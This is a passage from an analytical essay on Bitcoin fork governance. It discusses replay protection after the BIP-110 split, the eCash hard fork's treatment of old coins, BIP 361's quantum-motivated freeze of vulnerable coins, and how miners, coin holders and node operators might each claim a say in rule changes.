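Owners can protect themselves by separating their coins. One way is to combine a coin with a tiny amount of money that exists on only one branch, such as part of a mining reward from after the split, which makes the payment invalid on the other branch. But miners must wait 100 blocks before spending a reward, and those on the BIP-110 branch found far fewer blocks than that under its original puzzle, so the money for this could come only from the main chain. Some people did separate their coins in August. According to *Brainstorming*, a few of the payments in the branch's first two blocks spent coins that went somewhere else on the main chain.

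Building replay protection into a new branch, by changing its transaction format so that neither branch accepts the other's payments, is safer and puts the work on the people who want the split. The drawback for them is that wallets and exchanges must treat the branch as a new currency. BIP-110's supporters thought their branch was Bitcoin, which probably made them less willing to add this protection.

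Sztorc's eCash, a hard fork that began in stages in August 2026, offers something in between. It gives bitcoin owners a matching balance on a new chain designed to support other blockchains alongside it. Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin Holders Prepare for Matching eCash (ECX) Balances* reports that the official eCash software offers optional replay protection and warns users before they make a payment. People who don't use that software, who are also the least likely to know they own eCash, may move it without realising when they spend bitcoin.

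### Restrictions on coins people already own

The hardest cases under the consent test are rules that prevent people from spending their existing coins. BIP-110 avoided most of this problem by exempting coins that already existed at activation. *BIP 361* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a soft fork that can't exempt old coins, because its purpose is to stop thieves from taking them.

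A powerful enough quantum computer could use a coin's public key to work out the private key that controls the coin. According to BIP 361, more than 34% of all bitcoin had a visible public key on 1 March 2026. The proposal would stop people from sending money to vulnerable types of address about three years after activation. Two years later it would block ordinary payments from those addresses, and miners who hadn't upgraded would risk producing invalid blocks.

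Owners who missed the deadline could still recover their money if they could prove that they know the secret behind their keys. Most wallets made since 2012 generate all their keys from a single secret, and a thief with a quantum computer might find the key to one address without finding that secret. According to the proposal, if this works for most coins, the restriction would be "at most mildly confiscatory". But nobody knows how to do it for the oldest type of coin, whose owners have no secret beyond the key itself.

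The proposal fails a strict consent test, since some owners could lose access to their money without agreeing to the rule. Doing nothing also fails the test if quantum computers arrive, because thieves could take the same coins and sell them, probably lowering the price for everyone else. Owners who have lost their keys lose nothing from a freeze, but those who are in prison, or who have inherited a wallet without knowing it, could lose all their coins. Five years' notice makes these cases rarer but can't eliminate them.

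eCash treats old coins differently. Sztorc planned to give investors the new chain's copies of fewer than half of Nakamoto's estimated 1.1 million bitcoins, according to Unchained's *Bitcoin developer Paul Sztorc plans August hard fork dubbed eCash*. One critic called this theft, and others feared that it would set a precedent for any dormant address. The comparison with theft is doubtful, because Nakamoto's bitcoins stay where they are and nobody had a prior claim to coins on a chain that didn't yet exist. But eCash can't fairly describe itself as an equal gift to all bitcoin owners. The concern about precedent would be more serious if somebody proposed the same thing for Bitcoin itself.

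### Who gets a vote

Miners, coin holders and the people who run nodes all have a claim to be consulted.

| Voters | What gives a vote weight | What they can lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miners** | Hash power | Block rewards and the value of their machines | Pool operators usually decide for them |
| **Coin holders** | Coins | Savings | Custodians control many of the coins |
| **Node operators** | Number of nodes | Storage, bandwidth and reliable payments | One person can run thousands of nodes |

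How much support a rule change appears to have can depend on who is counted. After the BIP-110 split, Murch cited the 2.5% of blocks that had signalled as evidence that the network had rejected the proposal. In the discussion Atack opened, Greg Tonoski pointed instead to an estimated 18,000 nodes. Even if that figure was right, it didn't measure how many people ran those nodes or how much bitcoin they owned.

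A developer linked to Ocean objected that proof of work is pointless if miners decide what counts as valid. Bitcoin Well's *What BIP-110 Actually Proved* replied that the campaign had spent eight months asking miners to decide and couldn't reject miners' authority after losing. That is a fair criticism of the campaign, but it doesn't show that miners should have the final say. Their signals are useful because miners are easy to count, but most of the harm from a bad rule falls on others.

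Bitcoin Debates' *Market Governance FAQ* describes two broader theories of how to settle disputes. Under market governance, traders decide by buying one branch's coin and selling the other's. This gives influence to people with money at stake, but the rich have more influence, and people who keep their coins with a custodian may be unable to trade in time. Under the second theory, the rules change only with nearly unanimous support. That protects people from changes they dislike, but lets a small group keep rules that harm everyone else, as pools can when the signalling threshold is high.

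Node operators have the strongest claim to be heard on changes that raise their costs, and coin holders on changes that affect who can spend coins. But nobody has a reliable way to count either group. A practical compromise is to ask for evidence of support from several groups, such as signals from miners and public commitments from exchanges. This makes it harder for one group to impose a change that harms another, though it also gives each group a veto.

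### How far remedies can go

Optional features raise the fewest problems of consent because people can ignore them. But a rule that forbids something can't be optional, since it has to apply to people who would rather not follow it.

Long notice helps people who are willing to change but need time. Live Bitcoin News' *LayerTwo Labs announces Bitcoin fork eCash airdrop planned for BTC holders* reports that Sztorc deliberately gave four months' warning of eCash and said Bitcoin Cash had given users far less. Four months may be enough for an exchange to update its software, but not for someone who checks a wallet once every few years. Notice also does not help people who understand a change and oppose it.

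Compensation can make up for some of the remaining harm. Ocean, for example, promised to refund miners it had sent to the BIP-110 branch by default. Upgraded miners could in principle do the same after a soft fork. In the BIP 65 example, their extra income after the retarget equals what the other 5% lose, so they could refund the full loss and be no worse off than before. But a full refund would remove the reason to upgrade, so it would make more sense to pay for a limited time, or to pay only miners who had tried to upgrade and failed.

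Compensating coin holders is much harder. Nobody can easily tell whether someone lost money through replay or meant to make both payments, or whether the owner of a frozen coin still has the key, so preventing these losses is usually better than trying to repay them.

### When partial adoption is both stable and fair

A strict consent test would rule out almost every split. In the six-miner game, when two miners leave for a new branch, the value of a block to the other four falls from 1 to 0.75, so requiring their permission would let them veto anyone's departure. A more workable standard is that people shouldn't lose coins they already own, or rewards for blocks that were valid under rules they had a fair chance to learn about.

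By that standard, partial adoption can be both stable and fair when a change adds an optional feature and leaves other people's coins and blocks valid. Most miners may still have to enforce it, as with Taproot, but users can adopt it one at a time or never. A lasting split can also be stable and fair if replay protection keeps the two coins separate and each branch has enough buyers and miners to survive. Each group then gets the rules it wants, and miners can earn about the same on either branch once difficulty adjusts.

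Stability and fairness conflict when a change helps everyone only after most miners have adopted it. Inertial mining would make pay more proportional if enough pools used it, but the first small pools to try it would lose money. With a soft fork like BIP 65, the miners who wait to adopt it lose money instead, and their losses help make the new rule stable.

The conflict is sharpest for rules that freeze coins. BIP 361 would protect coins vulnerable to quantum computers only if nearly all miners and exchanges enforced it. In that case, an owner who had missed the deadline and couldn't use the recovery method would be unable to spend their coins. If many miners refused to enforce it, that owner could still find a miner to accept the payment, but so could a thief with a quantum computer.
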